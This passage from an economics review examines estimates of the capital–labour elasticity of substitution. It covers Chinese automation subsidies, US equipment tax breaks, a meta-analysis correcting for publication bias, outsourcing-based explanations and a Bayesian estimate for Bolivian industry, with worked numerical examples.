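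The regressions are a bigger source of doubt. They use 143 firms, and only 37 firms in the whole survey reported a subsidy. The standard error of the second regression alone implies a 95 per cent range for σ_M of about 2.0 to 5.5, and the first regression adds more uncertainty. Cheng and colleagues' twelve specifications all give estimates between 3.7 and 4.6 with LS_0 at 60 per cent, but they reuse the same firms, so their agreement is weak confirmation. In ten of the twelve, though not in the preferred specification, the subsidy is a weak predictor of investment by the usual statistical standard.

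Cheng and colleagues found no sign in the official documents that cities had favoured firms whose labour shares were already falling for other reasons, and their conclusion held when they controlled for firm size and political connections.

#### What "among automating firms" leaves out

The regressions include only the 171 surveyed firms, about a tenth of the total, that bought automation machines between 2015 and 2017. These firms had 656 employees on average, against 307 for all firms, and produced about 24 per cent of value added. The elasticity measures how much further such firms automate when machines get cheaper, not whether a firm without robots would buy its first one.

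Because so few firms automate, even a σ_M of 3.8 has a modest effect on the labour share of all firms together. In Cheng and colleagues' model, the labour share of automating firms falls by 4.1 percentage points, which lowers the overall share by only about one point. In the survey, the labour share fell by 2.6 points for all firms, weighted by size, and by 2.2 points for the automating ones. Automation by these firms therefore cannot account for most of the decline in the sample.

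The elasticity of 3.8 also can't safely be applied to large price changes. Cheng and colleagues calculate that an 80 per cent fall in the price of automation machines would cut the labour share of automating firms by 20.8 percentage points, but they warn that this stretches a linear approximation. The CES formula gives a cut of about 33 points, which would leave production workers with almost nothing. An 80 per cent fall is plausible, since quality-adjusted robot prices fell by that much between 1990 and 2004. It is more plausible that the elasticity declines as firms run out of tasks that suit the machines.

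### Tax breaks for equipment in the United States

A firm that buys a machine normally deducts its cost from taxable income over several years. The American policy of bonus depreciation lets the firm deduct part of the cost at once. The total deduction does not change, but an earlier deduction is worth more. For a firm with a 35 per cent tax rate and a 7 per cent discount rate, the tax savings on a $1,000 computer would normally be worth $307 today, compared with $329 with a 50 per cent bonus.

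Curtis, Garrett and colleagues (2021), in *Capital Investment and Labor Demand*, compared plants that gained a lot from deducting equipment costs sooner with plants that gained less. The gain is larger when firms would otherwise have to spread the deduction over more years. The length of that schedule depends mostly on what a firm uses the equipment for. For example, it is five years for equipment that cuts timber and seven for equipment that makes pulp and paper. Curtis and colleagues treated the third of industries with the slowest schedules as the favoured group. They followed the same plants from 1997 to 2011 in Census Bureau data, which gave them about 160,000 yearly observations.

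The two groups of plants followed parallel trends before 2001. Afterwards, investment was 15.8 per cent higher on average at the favoured plants.

| Outcome at favoured plants, relative to the others | Difference by 2011 |
|---|---|
| Capital stock | +7.8% |
| All employees | +9.5% |
| Production workers | +11.5% |
| Other workers | +8.1% |
| Average earnings per worker | −2.7% |
| Sales | +7.5% to +8.1% |

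Equipment grew three times as much as buildings, which mostly did not qualify for the bonus, so the tax break is a likely cause. Other changes after 2001 could have affected the favoured industries, but when Curtis and colleagues controlled for Chinese imports, robots, skill and capital intensity, the average employment effect fell only from 7.9 to 6.9 per cent.

Average earnings fell because the new workers were younger and had less schooling. After Curtis and colleagues adjusted for the make-up of the workforce, pay had hardly changed. Productivity did not rise either.

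Employment rose by 9.5 per cent and earnings per worker fell by 2.7 per cent, so payroll rose by a little under 7 per cent, slightly less than sales. Labour's share of sales was therefore almost flat. Its share of the combined cost of capital and labour probably rose, because the plants had only 7.8 per cent more capital and paid less for each unit of it.

#### Reading the result through the employment rule

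The elasticity of employment with respect to the cost of capital, r, is s_K(σ − ε), so a rise in employment after r falls implies only that σ is below the plant's elasticity of demand, ε. Curtis and colleagues assume that capital is 20 per cent of cost and that ε is 3.5. They infer from the cost-weighted growth in all inputs that output rose by about 10 per cent, which under their assumptions implies that r fell by about 14.5 per cent.

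With those numbers, the tax break would have raised employment by about 8.7 per cent if σ were 0.5 and by about 6.5 per cent if σ were 1.25. It could therefore have created jobs even if capital and labour were gross substitutes.

If σ had been 0.5, the favoured plants would have had about 7 per cent more capital per worker than the others, but they had slightly less. Curtis and colleagues estimate an elasticity of −0.44 between capital and production workers, and they can reject any value above 0.13. Their estimate for capital and other workers is 0.73.

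The elasticity of substitution cannot be negative when there are only two inputs. With three, cheaper capital can lead a plant to use more production workers at the same output, provided it cuts enough other labour. Cost minimisation still requires capital to substitute for the two groups of workers combined. Curtis and colleagues impose this condition, and their estimate of the combined elasticity is almost exactly zero, the lowest value the condition allows. Without it, the data would imply a negative elasticity, because capital grew by 7.8 per cent while output grew by 10 per cent, even though capital had become cheaper. This suggests that σ for all workers was close to zero, and that the negative value reflects error in the capital figures or some cause other than the price of machines.

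The tax break could also have raised employment without any substitution between inputs, if firms spent some of the cash it gave them directly on hiring. The earlier deductions lowered the cost of investment by only about 2.5 per cent on average, far less than the 14.5 per cent required in the model. Curtis and colleagues explain the gap by noting that the bonus works like an interest-free loan, which is worth more to firms that struggle to borrow. A version of their model that allows for hiring with this cash still gives an elasticity of −0.15 or lower.

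The assumed ε of 3.5 also fits the study's design poorly, because it applies to a plant acting alone, whereas whole industries got the tax break. If the elasticity of demand for an industry's output is only about one, as Oberfield and Raval found, r would have to fall by 50 per cent to raise output by 10 per cent, which is not believable. The estimate of σ is still low when ε is one, at about −0.15, but the size of the fall in r is not well established.

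By the same rule, the two studies differ less on jobs than on income shares. In Cheng and colleagues' model, ε is about 4 because firms' prices are about a third above cost. σ_M is 3.8, so the two elasticities nearly cancel, and a subsidised Chinese firm would keep roughly the same number of workers while a larger share of its income went to robots.

### How 3.8 and 0.5 can both be right

The studies cover different machines. The tax break applied to all kinds of equipment, and robots were less than 0.3 per cent of equipment investment worldwide in those years, according to a study that Curtis and colleagues cite. Cheng and colleagues looked at robots and computer-controlled machines. When they repeated their analysis for ordinary equipment in the same Chinese firms, they found no significant effect on the labour share, although they note that subsidies for such equipment may not have varied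 in a way that would let them measure one.

#### A plant with a few robots

Suppose a plant spends 70 per cent of its capital and labour costs on workers and 30 per cent on capital. Automation machines and workers have an elasticity of 3.8. Ordinary capital has an elasticity of 0.5 with the bundle of workers and automation machines. Let s_M and s_O be the shares of cost that go to automation machines and ordinary capital, and let ℓ be labour's fraction of what the plant spends on labour and automation machines together. If the wage rises by one per cent and all capital prices stay the same, total capital per worker rises by

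σ = {s_O[0.5ℓ + 3.8(1 − ℓ)] + 3.8 s_M} / (s_O + s_M)

The term in square brackets is the response of ordinary capital per worker. It is slightly above 0.5 because robots replace some of the workers. The term in braces also includes the response of the robots, and dividing this sum gives an average over all capital.

| Automation machines' share of total cost | Overall σ |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.52 |
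| 1% | 0.65 |
| 3% | 0.95 |
| 5% | 1.23 |
| 10% | 1.88 |

In a plant where robots account for 1 per cent of cost, the correct estimate of σ for all capital is 0.65. The overall σ passes one when automation machines reach about 3.3 per cent of cost, or a ninth of all capital. The share was far below that for American equipment in the years of the tax break, but far above it in the automating firms that Cheng and colleagues studied, at around 19 per cent on their own figures.

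Automation machines' share of cost grows as they get cheaper. A plant where that share starts at 1 per cent would cross the threshold if the machines' price fell by about 37 per cent and wages stayed the same. An overall σ of 0.5 or 0.65 measured in one decade may therefore not hold in the next.

A mix of firms has a similar effect. If firms with a σ of 1.88 produce 23.5 per cent of value added and the rest have a σ of 0.5, the average σ is about 0.8. Adding the 0.3 from customers' switching in the earlier American example would bring the sector close to one.

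#### Why only some firms automate

Hubmer and Restrepo (2023), in *Not a Typical Firm*, offer a reason why the firms differ. A carmaker that wants to automate welding has to buy the robots and pay engineers to reorganise the plant, redesign some products and program the machines. The engineering cost is the same whether it builds ten thousand cars or a million. A large firm can spread that cost over more sales, so it automates at machine prices where a small firm would still weld by hand.

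In an American survey of 300,000 firms covering 2016 to 2018, the largest one per cent of firms in each industry were 1.71 times as likely to use automation technologies as firms just above the middle of the size range, and about three times as likely to use robots. The largest listed manufacturers also became much more capital-intensive. One per cent more capital raised their output by about 0.11 per cent in the 1960s and 1970s and by about 0.31 per cent after 2000.

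In Hubmer and Restrepo's model, a fall in the price of capital lowers the labour share at large firms and raises it at the median firm. Large firms pay the fixed cost of automating more tasks, so capital and labour are gross substitutes for them. The median firm automates no more tasks and only pays less for the machines it already uses. Its labour share rises because it cannot easily shift between tasks.

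This explains why labour's share in American manufacturing as a whole fell by 20 percentage points between 1982 and 2012, while the share at the median firm rose from 71 to 74 per cent from the 1980s on. If all firms had the same σ above one, the median firm's share would have fallen too. Hubmer and Restrepo conclude that cheaper capital, concentrated in tasks that workers used to do, explains most of the decline in the sector's labour share, and that a shift of sales to firms with high profit margins explains little of it.

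The size of the fixed cost is inferred from the adoption gap between large and small firms, which is a weak point. Large firms may also have better managers or easier credit, in which case the estimate would be too high. There is some direct support for a fixed cost, since integrating industrial robots costs far more than the robots themselves.

With a fixed cost, the measured σ also depends on the size of the price change. The American tax break lowered the cost of a machine by 2 or 3 per cent, and few firms would reorganise a plant for that. The Chinese subsidies cut the price by about 11 per cent, and Cheng and colleagues studied only firms that had already decided to buy. The larger price cut and the restriction to buyers both raise their estimate relative to the American one.

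#### Evidence that does not fit

A second Chinese study, *Estimating Capital Labor Substitution in China* (Meng and Zhang, 2024), used a tax reform that changed the cost of capital in general, and estimated an elasticity of 3.5 within firms and 4.3 for manufacturing as a whole. If these estimates are right, Chinese manufacturers substitute between workers and machines of every kind, not just robots, several times more readily than American manufacturers do. This conflicts with the results of Cheng and colleagues, who found no effect for ordinary equipment.

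The type of policy cannot explain the gap, because Curtis and colleagues also studied a tax change. Chinese factories may have had more hand work left to mechanise, or the two models may produce very different elasticities from similar responses. Under the fixed-cost account, a broad tax cut should produce a low elasticity at most firms, so Meng and Zhang's result is the strongest reason to doubt that the type of machine explains the whole gap.

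Dinlersoz and Wolf (2018), in *Automation, Labor Share, and Productivity*, used a 1991 US government survey of plants in five industries, chosen because advanced technology was common in them. More automated plants paid a smaller share of their sales to production workers, and that share fell more over the next five to ten years in plants that had recently invested in automation. Their estimates imply an elasticity above one between capital and production workers, unlike Raval's estimate for all American manufacturing. The survey does not show that automation caused these differences, since productive plants tend both to automate and to have low labour shares.

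### What robots have done to employment

Firms that adopt robots or other advanced machinery usually end up with more workers. Curtis and colleagues list several studies of individual firms that found this for robots and two that found it for more general technology. One of the two studied Finnish firms that received a technology subsidy, which makes it the closest parallel to the Chinese and American programmes. The other found that French manufacturers hired more after investing in automation because they became more productive and sold more. In Curtis and colleagues' own data, the tax break raised employment most in the industries that installed the most robots.

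Adopting firms add some of their jobs at the expense of their rivals. Comparisons across local labour markets count the rivals' losses too, which is one reason Acemoglu and Restrepo's regional estimates for robots are negative. Industry-level studies fall in between. Curtis and colleagues cite one that found employment rose with robot adoption and another that found no fall.

The American tax break's effect on employment was about as large in state-level totals for whole industries, which include plants that opened or closed, so the gain is less likely to have come at rivals' expense. However, the estimate compares industries that gained more from the policy with those that gained less, so it does not account for losses in the second group.

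Economists have long expected new machinery to favour skilled workers, but Bijnens, Humlum and Vanormelingen (2026) note in *Integrators* that investing firms have expanded without changing their mix of skills. They hypothesise that firms often do not hire workers with the skills that new machinery needs most. If so, studies of the investing firm alone miss some of the labour that goes with the machine, such as the engineers who install it, and an elasticity estimated from that firm's payroll would overstate how well machines replace workers.

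## Why 3,186 published estimates disagree

The estimates so far run from about zero to more than four. In *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*, Gechert, Havranek and colleagues (2022) collected 3,186 estimates from 121 published studies to see which features of a study go with a high or low estimate. The average is 0.9, close to the value of one that the Cobb–Douglas function assumes, but they argue that this average is badly misleading and that the best single figure is 0.3.

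The collection covers studies that appeared up to August 2018 and allow a standard error to be calculated. The standard error measures how much an estimate would typically vary if the study were repeated with fresh data. Three quarters of the estimates lie between 0 and 1, 21 per cent are above one, and 4 per cent are negative. They cluster near zero and just below one, so random error around a single true elasticity is unlikely to explain the spread.

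### Publication bias

Theory rules out a negative elasticity when there are only two inputs, so an economist who finds one will reasonably suspect the data and try another specification. An estimate of 1.8 may be just as wrong, but it doesn't look impossible. If researchers drop estimates that are far too low and keep those that are far too high, even in good faith, the resulting publication bias pushes the published average above the true value.

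Suppose the true σ is 0.5 and ten teams estimate it, five with good data and five with poor data.

| Data | Standard error | Estimates | Average of all five | Average without the negative one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.1 | 0.35, 0.45, 0.50, 0.55, 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Poor | 0.6 | −0.40, 0.20, 0.50, 0.80, 1.40 | 0.50 | 0.73 |

If the team with −0.40 never publishes, a reader who averages the other nine gets 0.60. But the reader can also see that the noisier estimates are higher on average, which should not happen if everyone reports everything. The usual test is therefore a regression of the estimates on their standard errors:

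estimate = σ₀ + b × (standard error) + error

A positive b suggests publication bias, and σ₀ is the estimate that a perfectly precise study would give. In the example, b is 0.45 and σ₀ is about 0.46. This σ₀ is slightly too low because the straight line assumes some bias even in the precise estimates, but it is closer to 0.5 than the simple average is.

The discussion-paper version, Gechert, Havranek and colleagues (2021), includes a larger test on artificial data. They took an estimate of 0.55 that Pol Antràs had obtained from American data and recalculated it 500 times with random noise added, which gave an average of 0.53. They then discarded 80 per cent of the results that were negative or statistically indistinguishable from zero. The remaining 227 averaged 0.74, and the regression reduced this to about 0.52.

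In the real literature b is 0.88 and σ₀ is 0.49. Eight other versions of the test, including some that do not assume a straight line, put σ₀ between 0.43 and 0.55. Correcting for publication bias alone therefore lowers the elasticity from 0.9 to about 0.5. A fall of this size is not unusual in economics. Gechert (2024), a review of meta-analyses, puts the typical reduction in effect sizes at 45 to 60 per cent.

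Other signs of selection do not depend on this regression. By one method, positive estimates are six times as likely to be published as negative ones. In a narrow band around the conventional significance threshold of 1.96 standard errors, Gechert and colleagues found 30 estimates above the threshold and 9 below. A similar test suggests that authors favour results consistent with σ = 1, but this evidence is weak because the test uses only 7 to 12 estimates.

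Noisy methods may also give high estimates for some other reason. Gechert and colleagues tried to rule this out by using only the part of the standard error that sample size predicts. The corrected mean fell further, to 0.28, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.04 to 0.47. This check isn't conclusive, since large samples tend to come from different kinds of data than small ones, but no version of the correction gives an average close to 0.9.

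### How Bayesian model averaging weighs the features

Correcting for publication bias treats all research designs as equally good. To find out which designs produce high or low estimates, Gechert and colleagues coded 71 features of the studies, such as the country, type of data and equation, and used 50 of them in the main analysis.

One regression with all 50 features would be imprecise, and choosing which to leave out would be arbitrary. Each feature can be in or out, so there are 2⁵⁰ possible regressions, about a thousand trillion. Bayesian model averaging gives each regression a prior probability, set before looking at the data, and a posterior probability, which is higher if the regression fits well with few features. It then averages the results of the regressions, weighted by their posterior probabilities.

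With two features, A and B, there are four possible regressions:

| Features included | Posterior probability | Effect of A |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5% | 0 |
| A only | 60% | −0.20 |
| B only | 5% | 0 |
| A and B | 30% | −0.16 |

The probability that A belongs in the regression is 60 + 30 = 90 per cent, and for B it is 35 per cent. The averaged effect of A is 0.6 × (−0.20) + 0.3 × (−0.16), or about −0.17. With 50 features there are too many possible regressions to run them all, so the computer uses a random search that mostly runs the more probable ones.

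Twenty-one features had an inclusion probability above 80 per cent. The standard error mattered most, which means that the sign of publication bias survives controls for 49 other features. These are some of the others, all with probabilities that round to 100 per cent:

| Feature of the study | Effect on the estimate of σ |
|---|---|
| Compares industries rather than countries or states | −0.19 |
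| Uses the labour equation rather than the capital equation | +0.28 |
| Uses a linear approximation to the production function | +0.24 |
| Normalises the production function | −0.28 |
| Estimates a short-run response | −0.38 |
| Deducts depreciation | −0.38 |

The labour equation uses the wage, and the capital equation uses the rental price, r. Normalising means measuring output and inputs relative to a base point, such as their sample averages, so that functions with different values of σ can be compared.

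### From 0.5 to 0.3

Gechert and colleagues lower their estimate of σ from 0.5 to 0.3 by making two judgements about study quality. They judge comparisons between industries to be better than comparisons between countries, because a country's wages are likely to be related to its efficiency and prices in ways that raise the estimate. They also judge that a study should use the capital equation, alone or with other equations.

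About 43 per cent of the estimates already compare industries. If the rest did too, the average estimate would fall by roughly 0.11. A third of the estimates use the labour equation, and switching them to the capital equation would lower the average by another 0.09.

The argument for the capital equation is that studies using both equations tend to get estimates close to those from the capital equation alone. This shows that the capital equation has more influence on the combined estimate, but not that it is correct. Errors in r pull its estimate towards zero, so the same errors could make the 0.3 estimate both stable and too low.

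#### How much depends on the definition of a good study

Gechert and colleagues also calculated the elasticity they would expect from an ideal study. They defined this as a study with recent data, a large sample, many citations and publication in a top journal that estimates a normalised production function jointly with both demand equations. The result is 0.30, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.01 to 0.60. They then changed these choices one at a time.

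| Design | Implied σ | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal study | 0.30 | −0.01 to 0.60 |
| Both demand equations, no production function | 0.35 | 0.07 to 0.64 |
| Quarterly data | 0.42 | 0.08 to 0.76 |
| Comparison of countries | 0.50 | 0.18 to 0.81 |
| Short-run response | −0.11 | −0.38 to 0.15 |

All of these are below one, and Gechert and colleagues conclude that Cobb–Douglas is indefensible whichever study design a researcher prefers. Their coefficients do not quite support that. If a researcher prefers to estimate the capital equation by itself with ordinary least squares, removing the effects of the joint system, the normalisation and the joint estimation method raises the implied elasticity from 0.30 to about 0.7. If the researcher prefers the labour equation by itself, the elasticity is about 1.0, the Cobb–Douglas value.

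These two figures are rough, and adding up separate effects can give wrong results, as the negative short-run elasticity shows. But they show that 0.3 is the net result of large adjustments in opposite directions. There is strong evidence that the average published σ is well below one, but much weaker evidence for 0.3 in particular, because that figure depends on agreeing which equation to trust. No such exercise can correct a mistake that every study shares.

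### The American studies on their own

*The Elasticity of Substitution Between Capital and Labour in the US Economy* (Knoblach, Roessler and Zwerschke, 2020) is a similar exercise using 2,419 estimates from 77 studies. It puts the long-run elasticity for the whole economy between 0.45 and 0.87. Most of its industry estimates do not differ significantly from that, and it rejects σ = 1 throughout. An earlier version, *The Elasticity of Factor Substitution Between Capital and Labor* (Knoblach, Rößler and Zwerschke, 2016), used 738 estimates and gave a narrower range of 0.6 to 0.7.

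The American range is higher than 0.3. Publication bias may be part of the reason, since Gechert and colleagues knew of no earlier study in this literature that had dealt with it. But the range fits well with Oberfield and Raval's estimate of 0.5 to 0.7 for American manufacturing.

The two meta-analyses also disagree on a more basic question, which is how much the treatment of technical change affects the estimates. Knoblach and colleagues find that it is the main reason estimates differ, while Gechert and colleagues find that allowing for biased technical change makes little systematic difference. Their samples differ, so both could be right. Neither result gets around the impossibility theorem, though, because a meta-regression can measure how far an assumption about technology moves the estimate of σ but cannot show whether the assumption is true.

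### Ruzic's explanation: two responses instead of one

Gechert and colleagues attribute the gap between the labour and capital equations to a fault in the labour equation. Ruzic (2023), in *Factor-Biased Outsourcing*, starts from the same collection of estimates and argues that both equations can be right. Estimates that use variation in wages average 0.85, and those that use variation in the price of capital average 0.45. Ruzic attributes the difference to firms also buying inputs from other firms.

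A packing plant that employs its own cleaners could hire a cleaning company instead. When wages rise, the plant buys more machines and also contracts out the cleaning. Both changes reduce the number of workers it employs, so capital per worker rises for two reasons. When machines get cheaper, the plant uses more of them in place of workers and contractors alike, but it has no new reason to contract out the cleaning, so capital per worker rises by less.

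Ruzic's general result needs only the mild assumption that a cost-minimising firm keeps the same input mix when wages, the rental price of capital and the price of bought-in inputs all rise by one per cent. The effects of the three prices on capital per worker must therefore add up to zero. With only two inputs, the responses to the wage and the rental price are equal and opposite, so a single σ describes both. With a third input, the two responses can differ in size, and the gap equals the effect of the third price.

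#### A numerical example

Ruzic illustrates this with one CES function inside another. Labour and bought-in inputs form a bundle, with an elasticity of substitution σ_in between them. The bundle combines with capital, with an elasticity of σ_out. β is the share of bought-in inputs in the bundle's cost.

When the wage rises by one per cent, the firm shifts towards bought-in inputs, and labour falls by βσ_in per cent relative to the bundle. The bundle also becomes (1 − β) per cent more expensive, so capital rises by (1 − β)σ_out per cent relative to it. Capital per worker therefore rises by

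βσ_in + (1 − β)σ_out

When r rises by one per cent, capital per worker falls by σ_out per cent. When the price of bought-in inputs rises by one per cent, it falls by β(σ_in − σ_out) per cent. If σ_in equals σ_out, the price of bought-in inputs has no effect, and a one per cent rise in wages raises capital per worker by as much as a one per cent rise in r lowers it.

With β = 0.6, σ_in = 1 and σ_out = 0.4, the effects in per cent are:

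| One per cent rise in | Capital per worker | Workers per unit of bought-in inputs | Capital per unit of bought-in inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The wage | +0.76 | −1.00 | −0.24 |
| The rental price of capital | −0.40 | 0 | −0.40 |
| The price of bought-in inputs | −0.36 | +1.00 | +0.64 |

Every column adds up to zero. The question "what is σ?" has two answers here, 0.76 and 0.40, and neither is an error.

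#### How a regression can find a σ above one when both answers are below it

Many studies regress capital per worker on the ratio w/r and leave out the price of bought-in inputs. Suppose this price stays the same while wages rise by 5 per cent and r by 4 per cent, so that w/r rises by about one per cent. If the elasticity of capital per worker is 0.76 with respect to wages and −0.40 with respect to r, capital per worker rises by 5 × 0.76 − 4 × 0.40 = 2.2 per cent. A researcher comparing this rise with the change in w/r would report a σ of 2.2 and conclude that capital and labour are gross substitutes.

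The 2026 version of *The Factor Bias of External Inputs* (Ruzic, 2026) describes the old disagreements as a case of this kind of omitted variable bias. The example is extreme, because a regression on many years of data would average out most of these accidents. But it shows that an estimate can be above one even when neither response is.

Ruzic's theory can't explain every dispute. It predicts higher estimates from variation in wages than from variation in the price of investment goods, but Karabarbounis and Neiman found an elasticity of 1.25 using the price of investment goods, while Raval found 0.3 to 0.5 using wages.

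### The evidence that bought-in inputs replace labour

Ruzic first compared the labour and capital equations within the same studies, which removes differences between countries, periods and authors. With more weight given to precise estimates, the average response is 0.71 to wages and 0.37 to the price of capital. For manufacturing alone, the figures are 0.71 and 0.34.

Ruzic describes the response to wages as 30 to 80 per cent stronger, and the 2026 version gives 40 to 80 per cent. These percentages are differences of 0.3 to 0.8 between elasticities, not relative increases. A response of 0.71, for example, is about twice as strong as one of 0.34.

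The estimated equations match the true responses less closely for labour than for capital. In the nested example, the capital equation gives the true response of 0.40 exactly. But if capital is a quarter of total cost, a regression of gross output per worker on the wage would give about 0.91, when the true response is 0.76. So the published labour equations probably overstate the response to wages even if Ruzic's model is right.

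The direct test uses US national accounts from 1963 to 2016, which separate the prices and quantities of capital, labour and bought-in inputs. Bought-in inputs are the largest of the three, at over 40 per cent of gross output for the whole economy and over 60 per cent for manufacturing in 2005. Ruzic regressed yearly changes in capital per worker on changes in the price of bought-in inputs, holding wages and the price of capital fixed.

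| Data and method | Effect of a 1% rise in the price of bought-in inputs on capital per worker | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Whole economy, simple regression | −0.53% | 0.28 |
| Same, with a time trend | −0.75% | 0.27 |
| Whole economy, using world commodity prices | −0.89% | 0.47 |
| Panel of sectors, simple regression | −0.23% | 0.06 |
| Panel of sectors, using world commodity prices | −0.93% | 0.42 |

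World prices of commodities for which the United States is not the main producer serve as an instrument to exclude price changes caused by American conditions.

All the estimates have the sign that Ruzic's theory predicts, but they are imprecise. The 95 per cent range for the third row runs from about zero to −1.8. Using yearly changes is also a problem. The capital stock hardly moves in a year, so capital per worker mostly falls when firms hire and rises when they lay people off. World commodity prices tend to rise in booms, when American firms are hiring, so the regression could pick up this pattern even if bought-in inputs replaced capital and labour equally.

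Bonilla, Munoz-Morales and Zarate (2026), in *Complements or Substitutes?*, a study of developing economies, find that labour and intermediate inputs are substitutes in manufacturing. This is independent evidence for part of Ruzic's mechanism, which also requires that intermediate inputs replace capital less readily than they replace labour.

### What this means for automation

If Ruzic is right, the cause of automation matters as well as its extent. The capital-price response applies when machines get cheaper, and the other, larger response applies when the minimum wage rises or workers are scarce.

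If r falls by 20 per cent at a manufacturing plant where labour is 70 per cent of the combined cost of capital and labour, the capital-price response of 0.34 means that machines per worker rise by about 8 per cent and labour's share rises to about 73 per cent. With the wage response of 0.71, machines per worker would rise by about 17 per cent and labour's share would be about 71.3 per cent. Taking σ from a study of wages would therefore overstate the increase in machines per worker by a factor of about two.

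Both numbers describe capital in general. The estimate of 3.8 for Chinese robots also came from a change in the price of machines, so 0.34 is not an upper limit for automation capital. Automation can also be missing from the plant's accounts altogether. If a contractor buys the robots and sells the packing as a service, the accounts show a fall in the price of a bought-in input, and the plant's capital per worker rises although it has bought no machines.

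### Could errors in r produce the same gap?

Differential measurement error is a simpler explanation for the gap between 0.71 and 0.34. Researchers can observe wages but usually have to construct r, and random errors in r pull the capital equation's estimate towards zero. Ruzic mentions this rival explanation, which León-Ledesma and colleagues had proposed, but the draft's meta-analysis does not test it directly.

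Errors in r could turn a true 0.71 into 0.34 only if they made up about half of the variance in measured r. Goolsbee, in *The Importance of Measurement Error in the Cost of Capital*, found that errors make up about 20 per cent of the variance in the tax component of r for equipment. If that held for r as a whole, a true 0.71 would appear as 0.57, which explains a little over a third of the gap. But Goolsbee also found that conventional estimates of how taxes affect investment may be off by as much as a factor of four, and errors of that size would be more than enough to explain the whole gap.

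The labour equation is biased towards one because workers differ in skill. If the true σ is 0.5 for both equations, errors that made up about a third of the variation in r would produce the observed 0.34, and skill differences that accounted for about 42 per cent of the variation in wages would produce the observed 0.71. Neither share is implausible, so these two biases could explain the gap without bought-in inputs.

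Slow adjustment of capital could also make the capital equation's estimates too low. Ruzic found that the gap is still about half as large in studies that model this adjustment.

Chirinko and Mallick's estimate of about 0.4 is a reason to doubt that noise explains everything, because their filter should have removed much of the random error in r. But the filter would not remove errors that last for many years, or correct a wrong assumption about interest rates or depreciation.

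## How a Bayesian mixed-effects model estimates the elasticity

Suppose a regression estimates the elasticity of substitution, σ, at 1.2 with a standard error of 0.4. Conventional statistics does not give the probability that the true value is above one, because it treats σ as a fixed number and attaches probabilities only to the estimates that repeated samples would produce. Bayesian statistics does give this probability, but the researcher has to state which values of σ were plausible before looking at the data. A Bayesian mixed-effects model applies this approach to many firms, industries or countries at once, with some parameters common to all of them and others specific to each. Economists have fitted such models to data on Vietnamese manufacturers, among others.

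### Prior, likelihood and posterior

Suppose σ can only be 0.5, 0.9 or 1.25. Based on earlier studies, a researcher gives these values prior probabilities of 50, 40 and 10 per cent. The researcher then gets an estimate of 0.8 with a standard error of 0.3. The likelihood of each value is how probable that estimate would be if the value were true. Multiplying each prior probability by the corresponding likelihood, then rescaling the results to add up to 100 per cent, gives the posterior probabilities.

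| σ | Prior | Likelihood (1 = perfect fit) | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.61 | 0.303 | 42% |
| 0.9 | 40% | 0.95 | 0.378 | 53% |
| 1.25 | 10% | 0.32 | 0.032 | 5% |

The data have halved the probability of the highest value and made 0.9 the most probable. If the standard error had been 0.05 instead of 0.3, the likelihood would have ruled out 0.5 and 1.25 almost completely, and the prior would hardly have mattered. If it had been 3, the posterior would have been nearly identical to the prior.

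In practice σ can take any positive value, and the model has other unknowns, such as the size of the random errors, so the posterior usually cannot be calculated exactly. Markov chain Monte Carlo approximates it by simulation. The computer generates a long list of values of the unknowns, each depending on the one before, so that values appear in proportion to their posterior probability. If 200 of 10,000 simulated values of σ are above one, the posterior probability that σ exceeds one is about 2 per cent.

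### Nine observations from Bolivia

Gonzales Martínez's *Bayesian MC2 estimation of the capital-labor substitution elasticity in developing countries* applies this method to Bolivian industry, for which only nine yearly observations between 1996 and 2006 were available. It uses the standard labour-demand equation, in which σ is the slope of log output per worker on the log real wage. Ordinary least squares gave a σ of 0.10 without a time trend and −0.03 with one, and theory rules out a negative σ.

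For the prior, Gonzales Martínez averaged six numbers: estimates for Peru (0.33), Mexico (0.74) and Chile (0.76), two values from theoretical work (0.50 and 0.60) and one expert's view of Bolivia (0.80). The average is 0.62, and the standard deviation of the six is 0.18.

The simulation used a Gibbs sampler, which draws one group of unknowns at a time while holding the others at their latest values:

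1. Start with a guess at the variance of the random errors.
2. Given that variance, draw the intercept and σ from a normal distribution. Its centre is a compromise between the prior and the least-squares estimate, and it lies closer to the estimate when the errors are small.
3. Given the intercept and σ, calculate how far the equation misses each observation, and draw a new variance to match.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are 1,100 draws. Discard the first 100, which may still reflect the initial guess.

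Gonzales Martínez ran the simulation twice, and the results agreed. Comparing runs is the standard check that a simulation has converged to the posterior distribution.

The estimated σ was 0.63, with a 95 per cent probability of lying between 0.26 and 0.99. Gonzales Martínez concludes that capital and labour are gross complements in Bolivian industry, although the 99 per cent interval, from 0.16 to 1.09, includes one.

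But the prior alone gives 0.62, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.27 to 0.98 and a 99 per cent interval from 0.15 to 1.09. The nine observations changed almost nothing because a second prior, on the variance of the errors, allows for errors so large that the data cannot shift σ. Gonzales Martínez chose this prior so that the simulation would converge quickly. It centres on a variance of about 10, so output per worker in a typical year could be more than twenty times higher or lower than the equation predicts. It also carries as much weight as 100 observations, so the nine real ones can barely change it.

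The least-squares results imply a standard error of about 0.1. Combining 0.10 ± 0.1 with the prior of 0.62 ± 0.18, and ignoring the intercept, would give a σ of about 0.22. That may well be further from the truth than 0.62, since nine years of survey wages are poor data and errors in wages pull the estimate towards zero, so preferring the prior is defensible. But the estimate of 0.63 is not new evidence about Bolivia. Gonzales Martínez notes that it agrees with earlier low estimates for developing countries, but three of those estimates went into the prior.

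### How much data it takes to see θ

Nine observations are an extreme case, but a prior can also dominate in a sample of a thousand firms if the researcher fits the production function itself. The reason lies in the standard approximation to the CES function, which Jan Kmenta published in 1967 and derived by expanding the function around θ = 0, the Cobb–Douglas case. Writing k for ln(K/L), it is

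ln(Y/L) ≈ ln γ + δk − ½θδ(1−δ)k²

As before, θ appears only in the squared term, which adds a slight bend that is hard to detect unless capital per worker varies widely. Output flattens out as firms add machines per worker if θ is positive (σ below one), and curves upwards if θ is negative.

Suppose δ is 0.3 and k is measured relative to the average firm. A firm with 20 per cent more capital per worker than average would produce only about half a per cent more if σ were 1.25 than if it were 0.5. For a firm with four times the average, the difference would be 27 per cent. The table gives the standard error of θ for 1,000 firms, assuming that δ is known and that output per worker also varies by about 50 per cent for unrelated reasons.

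| Standard deviation of k | Standard error of θ |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.43 |
| 1.0 | 0.11 |
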